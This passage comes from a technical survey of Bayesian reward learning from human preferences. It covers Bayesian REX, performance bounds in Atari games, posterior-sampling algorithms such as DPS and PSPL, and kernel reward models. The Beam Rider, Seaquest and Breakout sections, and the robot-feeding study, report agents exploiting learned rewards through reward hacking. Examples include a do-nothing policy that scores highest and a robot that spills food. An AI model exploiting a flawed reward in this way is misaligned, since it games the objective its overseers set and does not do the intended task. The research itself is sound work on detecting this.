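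The features come from a neural network that turns four successive screen images into 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues train the network on the demonstrations with several tasks at once. It learns to predict from the features which of two demonstrations ranks higher, which action the player took between two states, what comes next and how many steps separate two states. It also learns to reconstruct the images. Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and compute the sum $\Phi_i$ once for each demonstration.

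Most of the speed comes from these cached sums. For 12 demonstrations of 1,500 steps, they replace 18,000 passes through the network per candidate reward with 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. The number of multiplications does not depend on the length of the demonstrations.

The two likelihoods need different kinds of data. In small grid worlds, where both methods are feasible, the older method had an average loss of 0.033 with five optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX had an average loss of 0.421 with five ranked random trajectories. With ten of each, the losses were 0.020 for the older method and 0.019 for Bayesian REX. When all the demonstrations were optimal and the researchers had to add random trajectories as the worse options, Bayesian REX did worse than the older method, and more data helped it little.

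### One step of the random walk

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces the samples. From the current weights $w$, one step works as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to each of the 64 weights, then rescale the result to length 1. This gives the proposal $\tilde w$.
2. Multiply $\tilde w$ by the 12 cached sums to get the return of each demonstration, and compute the probability of all the labels.
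3. If the proposal makes the labels more probable than $w$ does, move to it. Otherwise, move to it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods, and stay at $w$ if the move fails.

For example, if the log-likelihood falls from −20 to −21, the walk accepts the proposed weights 37% of the time. The probability of proposing a step depends only on the angle between the old and new weights, so a step from $w$ to $\tilde w$ is as likely to be proposed as the reverse, and the acceptance ratio needs no correction. In the long run, the walk then visits each region of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability.

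The prior is uniform over unit-length weight vectors, excluding those that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return. Brown and colleagues run 200,000 steps, discard the first 5,000 and keep every twentieth of the rest, which leaves 9,750 samples.

These samples are far from independent. A proposal moves the weights by only about 0.04 on a sphere of radius 1. If the labels gave no information and the walk accepted every proposal, the 195,000 remaining steps would be equivalent to only about 77 independent samples. The labels narrow the region the walk has to cover, but rejected proposals slow it down. For the game Seaquest, the noise was ten times larger, so the walk moved faster. Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing, meaning that the walk's position soon stops depending on where it started, among the conditions for their safety bound. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*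 (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier version of the work, plotted three of 65 weights for one game, and these appeared to mix rapidly.

### Scores in five games

The demonstrations came from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), who introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX fits one neural reward function to rankings by maximum likelihood. For each game, they saved an agent at 12 stages of its training and recorded one play from each. The 12 plays form 66 pairs, each labelled by the true game score. The learner received the screen images with the score and number of lives hidden.

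Bayesian REX therefore learned from error-free labels in these tests, and no person made the comparisons. For T-REX, crowd workers judged the same plays, and the majority vote of six answers per pair agreed with the true scores only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game.

Brown and colleagues trained one agent on the posterior mean reward and another on the MAP reward. The table gives average true scores over 30 plays:

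| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

Both versions beat the best demonstration in every game, though only barely in Seaquest with the MAP reward. Bayesian REX beat T-REX in three games out of five. The T-REX scores are the best of three training runs, which favours T-REX.

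In Enduro, the policy trained on the mean reward scored more than three times as much as the one trained on the MAP reward. In Beam Rider and Breakout, the differences are within the variation between plays. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior, but this doesn't guarantee that it does better than the MAP policy under one particular true reward.

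The scores are weak evidence about the benefit of sampling, because T-REX also lacks the extra tasks used to train the features. With features trained only on those tasks, Bayesian REX scored at most 180 in Beam Rider and 0 in Enduro. With features trained only on the rankings, it scored between 3,800 and 4,300 in Beam Rider. In Space Invaders, features trained only on the rankings gave the best scores, about 1,400 to 1,500.

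### A lower bound on a policy's value

The main use of the posterior is to evaluate a policy without access to the true score. Let $\Phi_\pi$ be the average sum of features over 100 plays of policy $\pi$. The policy's value under weights $w$ is $w^\top\Phi_\pi$, so a single matrix multiplication gives its value under every sampled reward. Brown and colleagues take the 5th percentile of these values as a lower bound. If the model and prior are right, the true value is above this bound with a posterior probability of 95%. The values are on the scale of the learned reward, not in game points, so they are useful mainly for comparing policies.

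Brown and Niekum (2017) introduced this kind of bound in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for small problems, where they could recompute the optimal policy for every sample. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses such bounds to determine when a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

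Even a disastrous reward does not affect this bound if that reward and all similarly bad ones make up less than 5% of the posterior. The pessimistic approach described earlier instead uses the worst reward in a confidence set.

In Beam Rider, the player shoots enemy ships. The researchers compared four partly trained agents, A to D, with a policy that does nothing. Doing nothing scores no points, but the game continues until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps.

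| Policy | Mean value | 5% bound | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

Doing nothing ranks first by the mean and last by the bound. An agent trained or selected on the mean alone could therefore exploit the learned reward, which is known as reward hacking.

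Much of this result comes from the length of the game. Better demonstrations tend to last longer, so many rewards that fit the rankings give a small positive amount for every step. The prior may strengthen this effect, because it requires even the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return. The mean reward per step for doing nothing is about one-nineteenth of policy D's, but doing nothing lasts 34 times as long. The uncertainty also grows with length. The gap between the mean and the bound is about 0.017 per step for doing nothing and 0.009 for policy D, so doing nothing is only about twice as uncertain per step, but over 100,000 steps this puts its bound far below zero. Comparing the mean reward per step would also have ranked doing nothing last.

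### When the bound is wrong

Breakout gave a less favourable result. The player bounces a ball to break layers of bricks, and the do-nothing policy never releases the ball. The researchers also evaluated the agent trained on the MAP reward, and it was by far the best player. They then added two plays to the 12 demonstrations, ranking one by this agent above all the others and one of doing nothing below them, and sampled again.

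| Policy | True score | Mean before | Bound before | Mean after | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on MAP reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the additions, the bound ranked the best policy last and ranked doing nothing above policy A. Brown and colleagues suggest that the best policy's bound was low because its play was unlike the demonstrations. The best demonstration scored only 32, so none showed a player reaching the upper layers of bricks, and the rankings couldn't rule out that breaking those bricks is bad. A low bound can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or that the demonstrations contain little evidence about it.

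The bound of 1.0 for doing nothing also depends on the researchers having stopped the game after 7,000 steps. If the average features per step stayed the same, running it for 99,994 steps, as in Beam Rider, would raise the bound to about 14, above the bounds for all four partly trained agents.

Adding the two plays fixed both errors, which suggests that a little well-chosen feedback can be very informative. But the researchers then re-evaluated the same two policies that had produced those plays, so the test doesn't show whether the new posterior would recognise other good or bad behaviour. Ranking the do-nothing policy also required someone to think of it first.

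In Seaquest, the bound failed completely at first. Doing nothing had a true score of 0 but a mean of 2,472 and a bound of 842.5, while the best of the partly trained agents had a bound of about 25. Nearly all the sampled rewards overvalued doing nothing, and a quantile cannot reveal an error that the samples share. Adding one ranking of a do-nothing play lowered the bound for doing nothing to −578.

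A similar problem arose in Beam Rider when the researchers compared the first 2,000 steps of two agents, one trained on the true score and the other on the learned reward. The first scored 2,135 points with a bound of 19.5, while the second scored only 649 points but had a higher bound of 38.1. This is unsurprising, because training on a reward from the posterior favours behaviour whose return the posterior overestimates.

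The bound was more reliable for plays of equal length. One researcher played Beam Rider in four ways: well, badly, pretending to attack, and steering into enemy fire. Over 1,000 steps each, the bounds were 5.8, 4.5, 2.4 and 0.8, in the same order as the true scores. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing had a higher bound than one who scored 315 points but died sooner. When the researchers cut both plays to 600 steps, the order was correct.

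Simpler measures of uncertainty had different weaknesses. An ensemble of five T-REX networks ranked doing nothing below agents A to D in all five games, including Seaquest, but in three games it gave D, the most trained agent, a lower bound than A, the least trained. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random weights to approximate posterior samples, gave doing nothing the highest bound in Breakout and Seaquest.

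### What the frozen features can leave out

Each sample assigns different weights to the same 64 features. If the features omit something that matters, every sampled reward omits it, and the bound doesn't become more conservative. Brown and colleagues say the bound also requires good features, and they leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of hiding relevant information from a reward network. They simulated a robot feeding a patient and fitted neural rewards to comparisons based on the true reward. When the network could observe the food, the trained robot fed the patient successfully 97% of the time. When it could not, the robot succeeded 4% of the time, because it learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained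 on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

A learned reward can have such errors even when it predicts unseen comparisons accurately. In another of their tasks, where a robot arm reaches for a target, the learned reward predicted 96.6% of test comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time. It mostly spun its arm, a behaviour absent from the training data.

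The Breakout bounds also changed with the features. Brown and Niekum's 2019 version used features trained only on the rankings. It gave doing nothing a bound of −135 and the agent trained on the MAP reward a bound of 76, which is the correct order. The 2020 version used the same game and 12 demonstrations but reversed the order, so a different policy was rated safest. The two versions also normalised the weights differently and ran the do-nothing policy for different lengths of time, so the features may not be the only cause.

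Even with good features, 12 demonstrations leave most of the weights undetermined. The differences between their 12 feature vectors span at most 11 directions, so the labels give no information about at least 53 of the 64 directions, and there the posterior comes almost entirely from the prior. A policy's bound is tight if its features resemble a combination of those in the demonstrations, and wide otherwise.

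### Inverse temperature and unit length

Brown and colleagues set $\beta=1$ for the Atari games. Since the weights have length 1, $\beta$ and the scale of the features together determine how strongly a ranking narrows the posterior, and doubling all the features has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too high, the posterior gives mistaken labels too much weight and the bound is too optimistic.

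Brown and Niekum showed this in 2017 with experts who acted at random 20% of the time. Their bounds on a policy's loss were highly accurate when the inverse temperature $\beta$ was between 1 and 10, but the true loss often exceeded the bound when $\beta=50$. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) samples $\beta$ together with the weights instead of fixing it. But when the rankings contain no errors, as in the Atari tests, the likelihood of the best weights keeps rising with $\beta$, so the result would depend heavily on the prior for $\beta$.

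The likelihood also treats the 66 labels as independent, although they all follow from one ranking. As with the split rankings discussed earlier, this can make the posterior too narrow.

Twelve demonstrations with 64 features are normally separable, so the weights could grow without limit if their length weren't fixed. But fixing their length restricts them to the unit sphere, which is not convex, so the posterior is not log-concave and the theorems about fast sampling don't apply.

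Separate peaks can appear on a sphere, as in the task-vector example, but here the many undetermined directions prevent them. If a weight vector mostly gets the ranking wrong, turning it towards an undetermined direction shrinks all its reward gaps and makes the labels more probable, so the walk always has a way uphill. This argument fails once the demonstrations give information about every direction.

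Allowing vectors of any length up to 1 would restore the convex domain. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) does this for robot rewards. The flat prior would hardly change, because vectors longer than 0.9 make up 99.9% of the volume of a 64-dimensional unit ball. With the same likelihood, the posterior would be log-concave for any number of demonstrations.

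### Why the bound is not a frequentist guarantee

A frequentist 95% bound must hold in 95% of repeated data sets for every possible true reward. A 95% posterior quantile holds 95% of the time only on average, over true rewards drawn from the prior and labels drawn from the assumed model, so it can fail every time for a particular true reward.

Suppose a policy's value depends on a single weight that no comparison gives information about. Under a flat prior on the 64-dimensional sphere, that weight has a standard deviation of 1/8, so the 5% bound is about −0.21. If the true weight is −0.5, the bound is wrong in every data set, however many times people compare the same pairs. A pessimistic method with a valid confidence set would allow for the lowest possible weight, −1, so its bound would hold but be of little use.

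Brown and Niekum's 2017 experiments show how the Bayesian assumptions can help. In 200 random grid worlds, the 95% bound held 98% of the time. After a single demonstration, it was as tight as an existing frequentist guarantee would be after 23,146 demonstrations. However, they drew the true rewards at random and used a uniform prior, so the test came close to satisfying the assumption that makes the bound valid on average. The Atari games each had one fixed scoring rule, which was not drawn from a uniform distribution over 64 learned features.

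## Using a posterior to decide which behaviour to try next

Bayesian REX samples rewards from a posterior to evaluate existing policies. A learning agent can also use such samples to choose which policy to run next, while people are still making comparisons. This is useful when running a policy takes as much time or effort as asking a person about it, for example when nobody can simulate a robot's effect on people.

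### Regret and posterior sampling

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses while it learns. If the agent runs two policies $\pi_{i1}$ and $\pi_{i2}$ in round $i$ and $V(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, the regret after $N$ rounds is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, 2V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{i1}) - V(\pi_{i2}) \,\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than $N$, the average loss per round approaches zero. An agent that always follows its current best guess may never find a better policy, and one that never stops exploring keeps losing reward.

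Posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, handles this trade-off by drawing one reward from the posterior and following the policy that is optimal for it. The agent therefore chooses each policy with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is optimal. Suppose again that answer A has won two of three comparisons with B. Under a standard normal prior, A has a 65% probability of being better, so posterior sampling gives A 65% of the time and B 35%. As the evidence for A grows, it gives B less often.

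A comparison needs two answers, so the agent draws from the posterior twice. In this example, the two draws lead to different answers in 46% of rounds. In the other 54%, the person would be comparing an answer with itself, which gives no information.

### Two draws, two policies, one preference

Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), the algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues, applies this idea to tasks with many steps. Each round works as follows:

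1. Draw two models of the task from the posterior. Each model contains a reward for every state-action pair and the probabilities of the next state.
2. Compute the optimal policy for each model by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step.
3. Run each policy once in the real environment.
4. Ask the person which of the two trajectories they prefer.
5. Update the posterior.

Updating the transition probabilities only requires counting transitions, because the agent sees every state it reaches. The rewards are harder to update, because the credit for one answer has to be divided among all the state-action pairs in two trajectories.

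Novoseller and colleagues do this with Bayesian linear regression. They code each answer as $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ and assume that its expected value equals the difference in reward. If $x_i$ is the visit counts of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other, the estimated rewards are

$$\hat w = \tfrac12 M^{-1}\sum_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top .$$

This is least squares with a squared penalty, a convex problem with a closed-form solution.

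Suppose a traveller crosses a river by bridge or ferry and then takes the motorway or back roads. The person first prefers bridge and motorway to ferry and back roads, and then prefers bridge and back roads to ferry and motorway. With $\lambda=1$, the estimates are:

| State-action pair | After one comparison | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ferry | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Motorway | 0.1 | 0 |
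| Back roads | −0.1 | 0 |

The first answer could be due to either the crossing or the road, so the regression splits the credit equally. The second answer shows that the crossing mattered.

The algorithm draws rewards from a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\beta_n^2 M^{-1}$, where $\beta_n$ grows slowly with the number of comparisons. In units of $\beta_n^2$, the two answers reduce the variance of the difference between the bridge and ferry rewards from 2 to 0.4. Every trajectory uses exactly one crossing, so the variance of the sum of the two rewards stays at 2, and the sum doesn't affect which route is best.

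### The regret guarantee for DPS

For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, Novoseller and colleagues prove that with probability $1-\delta$, the expected regret of DPS grows asymptotically no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

They describe it as the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, trajectories of fixed length, a return that is the sum of the rewards at each step, and a choice probability that is linear in the difference in return.

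The usual regret proof for linear rewards doesn't carry over to comparisons. When an agent observes a noisy numerical reward for an option with features $x$, its loss is at most proportional to the uncertainty $\lVert x\rVert_{M^{-1}}$. The observation also multiplies the determinant of $M$ by $1+\lVert x\rVert^2_{M^{-1}}$. Since the determinant can grow only polynomially, the agent can only rarely make very uncertain choices. With comparisons, the agent loses reward on both trajectories, but only their feature difference enters $M$. If both trajectories share a low-reward feature, it cancels in the difference, so the agent loses reward on both without learning about that feature.

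The DPS proof therefore compares regret directly with information. Let $g_i$ be the expected loss of one of the two policies in round $i$, and $I_i$ the information the round is expected to give about which policy is optimal. If the transition probabilities are known, then $g_i^2 \le \tfrac{SA}{2} I_i$, so a policy can lose a lot only in a round that teaches a lot. There are at most $A^{Sh}$ deterministic policies for trajectories of $h$ steps, so the total information can't exceed $Sh\log A$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

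$$\sum_{i=1}^N g_i \le \sqrt{N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i^2} \le \sqrt{N\cdot\tfrac{SA}{2}\cdot Sh\log A}.$$

This argument requires draws from the exact posterior, but when answers have two possible values, the algorithm's Gaussian is only an approximation to it. The result is asymptotic because the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, and the proof doesn't bound how much the agent loses before its estimates of them are accurate.

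For a task with six states and two actions, the bound is about $10\sqrt T$. Under the linear model, two returns can differ by at most $\tfrac12$, so a pair of policies never loses more than 1 per round. With 50-step trajectories, the bound falls below this trivial limit only after about 10,000 rounds.

Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS with simulated answers in three environments, with 100 runs for each. The first was RiverSwim, a six-state task with a small reward that is easy to find and a large one that takes persistence to reach. The second was a set of random environments with ten states, and the third was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. DPS clearly outperformed an earlier preference method and came close to posterior sampling with the true rewards. In RiverSwim, most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect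 ones, because the noise helped them escape the small reward. Gaussian processes often assigned credit better than linear regression, although the regret guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Starting from a biased data set

Sometimes losses during learning don't matter as long as the final policy is good. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study this case, with an agent that starts with recorded comparisons and can then request new ones. Their algorithm, PSPL, forms a prior from the recorded comparisons and then makes two draws from the posterior each round, as DPS does. At the end, it returns the optimal policy for the MAP estimate.

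PSPL replaces the linear choice model with the logistic one and allows for a rater who misunderstands the task. The rater judges trajectories using weights drawn from a Gaussian centred on the true weights, with standard deviation $s$. A separate parameter describes how consistently the rater applies the drawn weights.

The loss of the final policy after $K$ new comparisons is, with high probability and ignoring logarithms, at most proportional to

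$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\,S^2AH^3}{K}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The factor $\delta_2$ shrinks exponentially with the number of recorded comparisons. Unlike the DPS result, this bound holds for a finite number of comparisons. For six states, two actions, 20 steps and 10,000 new comparisons, the full formula with 95% confidence and $\delta_2=1$ gives about 30, although the loss can't exceed 20. About 30 recorded comparisons by an error-free rater would reduce the bound to 1.

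An improvement this large can't hold for every data set. The formula contains no measure of coverage, so 30 comparisons of the same two trajectories count as much as 30 varied ones. The bound also approaches zero as $K$ grows, but because the same rater answers every question, even unlimited answers reveal only that rater's weights. Each true weight therefore remains uncertain by about $s$, which was only 0.02 in the main experiments.

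The logistic posterior has no closed form, so Agnihotri and colleagues approximate a draw by solving a randomised version of the MAP problem. They keep each new comparison with probability 75% and each recorded one with probability 60%, shift the centre of the prior at random, and minimise the resulting loss. The reward part of this problem is convex, so each draw needs one convex fit instead of a long random walk. But they chose the two percentages for performance, so the draws may be more or less spread out than the posterior.

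PSPL had lower regret than DPS in RiverSwim and Mountain Car, over five runs in which both started from the same 1,000 recorded comparisons. PSPL also received the rater's true parameters, which would have to be estimated for a real person.

### Random exploration in larger environments

The guarantees for DPS and PSPL require a finite list of states. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) instead assumes that some reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any given reward. The reward must still be linear in $d$ known features. Each round, the method fits the reward's weights by maximum likelihood, draws one reward from a Gaussian around the fit and trains a policy on that reward. A person then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

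With high probability, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor $\kappa$ is $1/\gamma$ from Zhu and colleagues' error bound, about 57 for reward gaps up to 4. The regret bound contains only $\sqrt\kappa$, about 7.5 in this example, instead of $\kappa$. It holds for a finite number of rounds and for any fixed true reward within the assumed limits, whereas the DPS guarantee is an average over the prior.

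Many earlier methods looked for the two policies whose difference in return was most uncertain, which means maximising a norm of their feature difference. This can be very hard because a norm is convex, and a convex function may have many local maxima. With a random draw from the posterior, the agent only has to solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

A second version centres the Gaussian on zero instead of on the fit. The drawn rewards then favour uncertain directions regardless of how good they look, so the agent may perform badly while it learns, but the loss of its final policy shrinks like $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$.

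A person would still have to answer a question after every round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore collect pairs of trajectories until asking about all of them would increase the determinant of the information matrix by a set factor. A greedy version of optimal design then selects questions from the batch until the selected questions are as informative as asking about every pair once. With ten features, feature sums of length at most 10 and a set factor of two, 10,000 rounds need at most about 170 batches. Batching worsens the regret bound by only a constant factor.

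In the worst case, keeping regret near $\sqrt T$ still requires a number of answers proportional to $T$. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, choosing which questions to ask greatly reduced the number of answers needed. The policies performed about as well as those trained on the true reward, but a program answered the questions instead of a person.

### When optimism asks the wrong questions

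The main alternative to random draws is optimism, where the agent assumes that uncertain options are as good as the data allow, and tries them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that some optimistic methods for language models choose suitable answers to explore but compare them with poorly chosen alternatives.

One of these methods, VPO, looks for a reward that fits the comparisons and also gives the best policy a large advantage over a fixed calibration policy. It then draws both answers for the next comparison from its updated policy. As in the earlier section on penalties, a larger $\eta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model.

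Suppose there are three possible answers, with true rewards of 1 for $a_0$ and 0 for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The calibration policy mostly chooses $a_0$, but the first comparison happens to be between $a_1$ and $a_2$. This comparison is consistent with a reward that ranks $a_0$ lowest and gives at least one of the others the maximum, $r_{\max}$. Optimism favours such a reward because it makes the calibration policy easy to beat. The updated policy therefore almost never chooses $a_0$, and the next comparison is again between $a_1$ and $a_2$.

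Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 in the penalised objective in every round after the first, up to round $e^{\eta r_{\max}}/2$. For $\eta r_{\max}=10$, this is about 11,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues simulated greedy sampling with $\eta=1$, where this kind of failure would hardly show.

Posterior sampling avoids this problem. Even if unlimited comparisons have shown that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equally good, the posterior for $a_0$ is still its prior. With independent standard normal priors, each draw ranks $a_0$ first with probability one half, so half of all rounds compare $a_0$ with another answer.

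Always drawing the second answer from a fixed reference policy creates a different problem. If the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible answer, two good answers will both beat it nearly every time, and the comparisons won't show which of the two is better. Two other methods, XPO and SELM, can be viewed as sampling this way.

Li and Yan solve both problems by calibrating against the current policy and comparing an answer from the new policy with one from the previous policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues pair their trajectories in the same way. For a finite set of answers to a single prompt, the regret grows like $T^{(1+\eta)/(1+2\eta)}$ and depends only polynomially on the number of answers and $r_{\max}$. The exponent is two thirds at $\eta=1$ and approaches one half as the penalty weakens. The theorem also assumes that the reference policy doesn't strongly favour answers that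 people clearly dislike.

### Rewards without a fixed list of features

All these guarantees assume either a finite set of options or a reward that is linear in known features. A Gaussian process removes both restrictions. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the rewards of any finite set of options are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(a,b)$ gives the covariance between the rewards of options $a$ and $b$. A common choice, the squared exponential kernel $e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$, makes rewards similar for options closer together than about $\ell$.

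A comparison depends on the difference between two rewards. The covariance between two such differences follows by expanding the product:

$$K\big((a,b),(c,d)\big) = k(a,c)+k(b,d)-k(a,d)-k(b,c).$$

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, use this kernel to fit a function $h(a,b)$ that gives the reward gap between any two options. If $z_i$ is the pair in comparison $i$, with the chosen option first, the fit minimises

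$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+e^{-h(z_i)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2 .$$

The norm is large for functions that vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely. At $\lambda=1$, the minimiser is the MAP estimate under the Gaussian process prior.

This search runs over infinitely many dimensions, but the representer theorem reduces it to $n$ numbers. Any function $h$ can be split into a weighted sum of the functions $K(\cdot,z_i)$ and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder is zero at every compared pair, so it doesn't change the loss, but it increases the norm. The best fit therefore has no remainder and has the form $h(z)=\sum_i\theta_iK(z,z_i)$. If $K$ now also stands for the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between compared pairs, the problem becomes

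$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-(K\theta)_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\theta^\top K\theta .$$

This is convex because a kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues. (Kayal and colleagues write the penalty as $\tfrac\lambda2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, but substituting the expansion gives $\theta^\top K\theta$.) Setting the gradient to zero shows that $\theta_i=(1-\sigma(h(z_i)))/\lambda$ gives the best fit, so the least expected answers again have the most influence.

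Suppose A beats B once, and a third answer C has a covariance of 0.8 with A and none with B. Each answer has a prior variance of 1, and $\lambda=1$. Nobody has compared C with anything, but the fit still gives it a reward:

| Pair | Fitted gap | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| C over B | 0.61 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| A over C | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

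The variances in the table come from the formula

$$\sigma_n^2(z)=K(z,z)-k_n(z)^\top(K+\lambda\kappa I)^{-1}k_n(z),$$

where $k_n(z)$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and the compared pairs. With $\lambda=1$, each comparison counts as a numerical measurement of the gap with noise variance $\kappa$, because the logistic loss has a curvature of at least $1/\kappa$. The table uses $\kappa=4$, the value for near-ties.

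### From variance to a confidence width

If the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers, the error in the predicted choice probability for a given pair $z$ is at most $\beta\,\sigma_n(z)$ with probability $1-\delta$, where

$$\beta = L\Big(B+\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{2\kappa}{\lambda}\log\tfrac2\delta}\Big).$$

$B$ is an upper bound on the norm of the true reward, and $L$ is the largest slope of the logistic function, at most ¼. The first term accounts for the penalty pulling the fit towards zero, and the second accounts for noisy answers. This width is very conservative. For two unrelated options, with gaps of up to 2 and $\lambda=1$, a 95% interval of ±0.1 requires about 1,900 comparisons of the same pair, whereas the usual formula for a proportion requires about 96.

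Kayal and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds so that it can use this width. Within a round, it always queries the pair with the highest variance, and the variance doesn't depend on the answers. At the end of the round, it removes every option that is worse, with high confidence, than another remaining option. With 10,000 comparisons, the rounds contain 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112 comparisons.

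The regret is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The information gain $\Gamma(T)$ is the largest value of $\tfrac12\log\det(I+K/\lambda)$ over all choices of $T$ comparisons, and serves as an effective number of features. It grows like $d\log T$ for a linear kernel with $d$ features. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential, it grows like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\nu$ is the smoothness.

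Two bounds from 2024 grow like $\kappa^2\,\Gamma(T)\sqrt T$ and $(\Gamma(T)T)^{3/4}$. With five inputs and $\nu=2.5$, $\Gamma(T)$ grows like $\sqrt T$, so neither bound shows that the average loss shrinks. The new bound does, because it grows like $T^{3/4}$. It also avoids $\kappa$ for large enough $T$, because only options with similar rewards remain after the first round, and the logistic function is steepest near ties.

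This rate matches the best possible rate for numerical scores, so learning from comparisons requires at most a constant factor more data than learning from scores, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kayal and colleagues call this argument informal because the lower bound for scores assumes Gaussian noise. In their experiments, the algorithm had lower regret than an earlier one on artificial functions and on 275 restaurants from Yelp, where they derived the comparisons from users' ratings.

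Other confidence sets remain valid when every question depends on earlier answers. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) constructs such sets by predicting each observation before it arrives. For 95% confidence, the set includes every parameter whose likelihood is at least one twentieth of the predictions' likelihood. The predictions' likelihood divided by the true parameter's likelihood has an expected value of at most 1, and the probability that this ratio ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. If the predictions gave A a 50%, 60% and 66% chance of winning and A won all three times, the set would contain all reward gaps above −1.30. For Bradley–Terry comparisons the set is convex, because the negative log-likelihood is convex.

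In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) always compare the answer of interest with a random one. They estimate its probability of winning by ordinary kernel regression, which has a closed form, so they don't need the logistic fit. The answer with the highest probability of winning also has the highest reward. Their method also chooses the prompts, picking the one whose best achievable value is most uncertain. The loss on the worst prompt shrinks like $\Gamma(T)/\sqrt T$, but the proof also assumes that the winning probability is smooth. They note that the approach doesn't work directly for language models, because a random sequence of tokens loses to almost any answer.

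### Kernel rewards for whole trajectories

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends kernel rewards to tasks with many steps. Its algorithm, PROSTO, is similar in structure to DPS. It fits one reward to the comparisons by kernel logistic regression, adds two independent draws of Gaussian process noise to it, plans a policy for each resulting reward, and collects one preference. The noise is largest for state-action pairs about which the comparisons provide little information. An exploration bonus for a whole trajectory wouldn't work, because the agent doesn't know in advance which states it will reach.

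Planning makes the analysis much harder because the estimated value of later steps becomes the regression target for earlier steps, so the confidence bounds have to hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. For a linear model, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate these value functions grows only slowly as the approximation becomes finer. For a rough kernel, this logarithm can grow like an arbitrarily high power of the required precision. Pavlovic and colleagues control this growth with stronger penalties, which keep the estimates smooth and reduce the noise needed for exploration.

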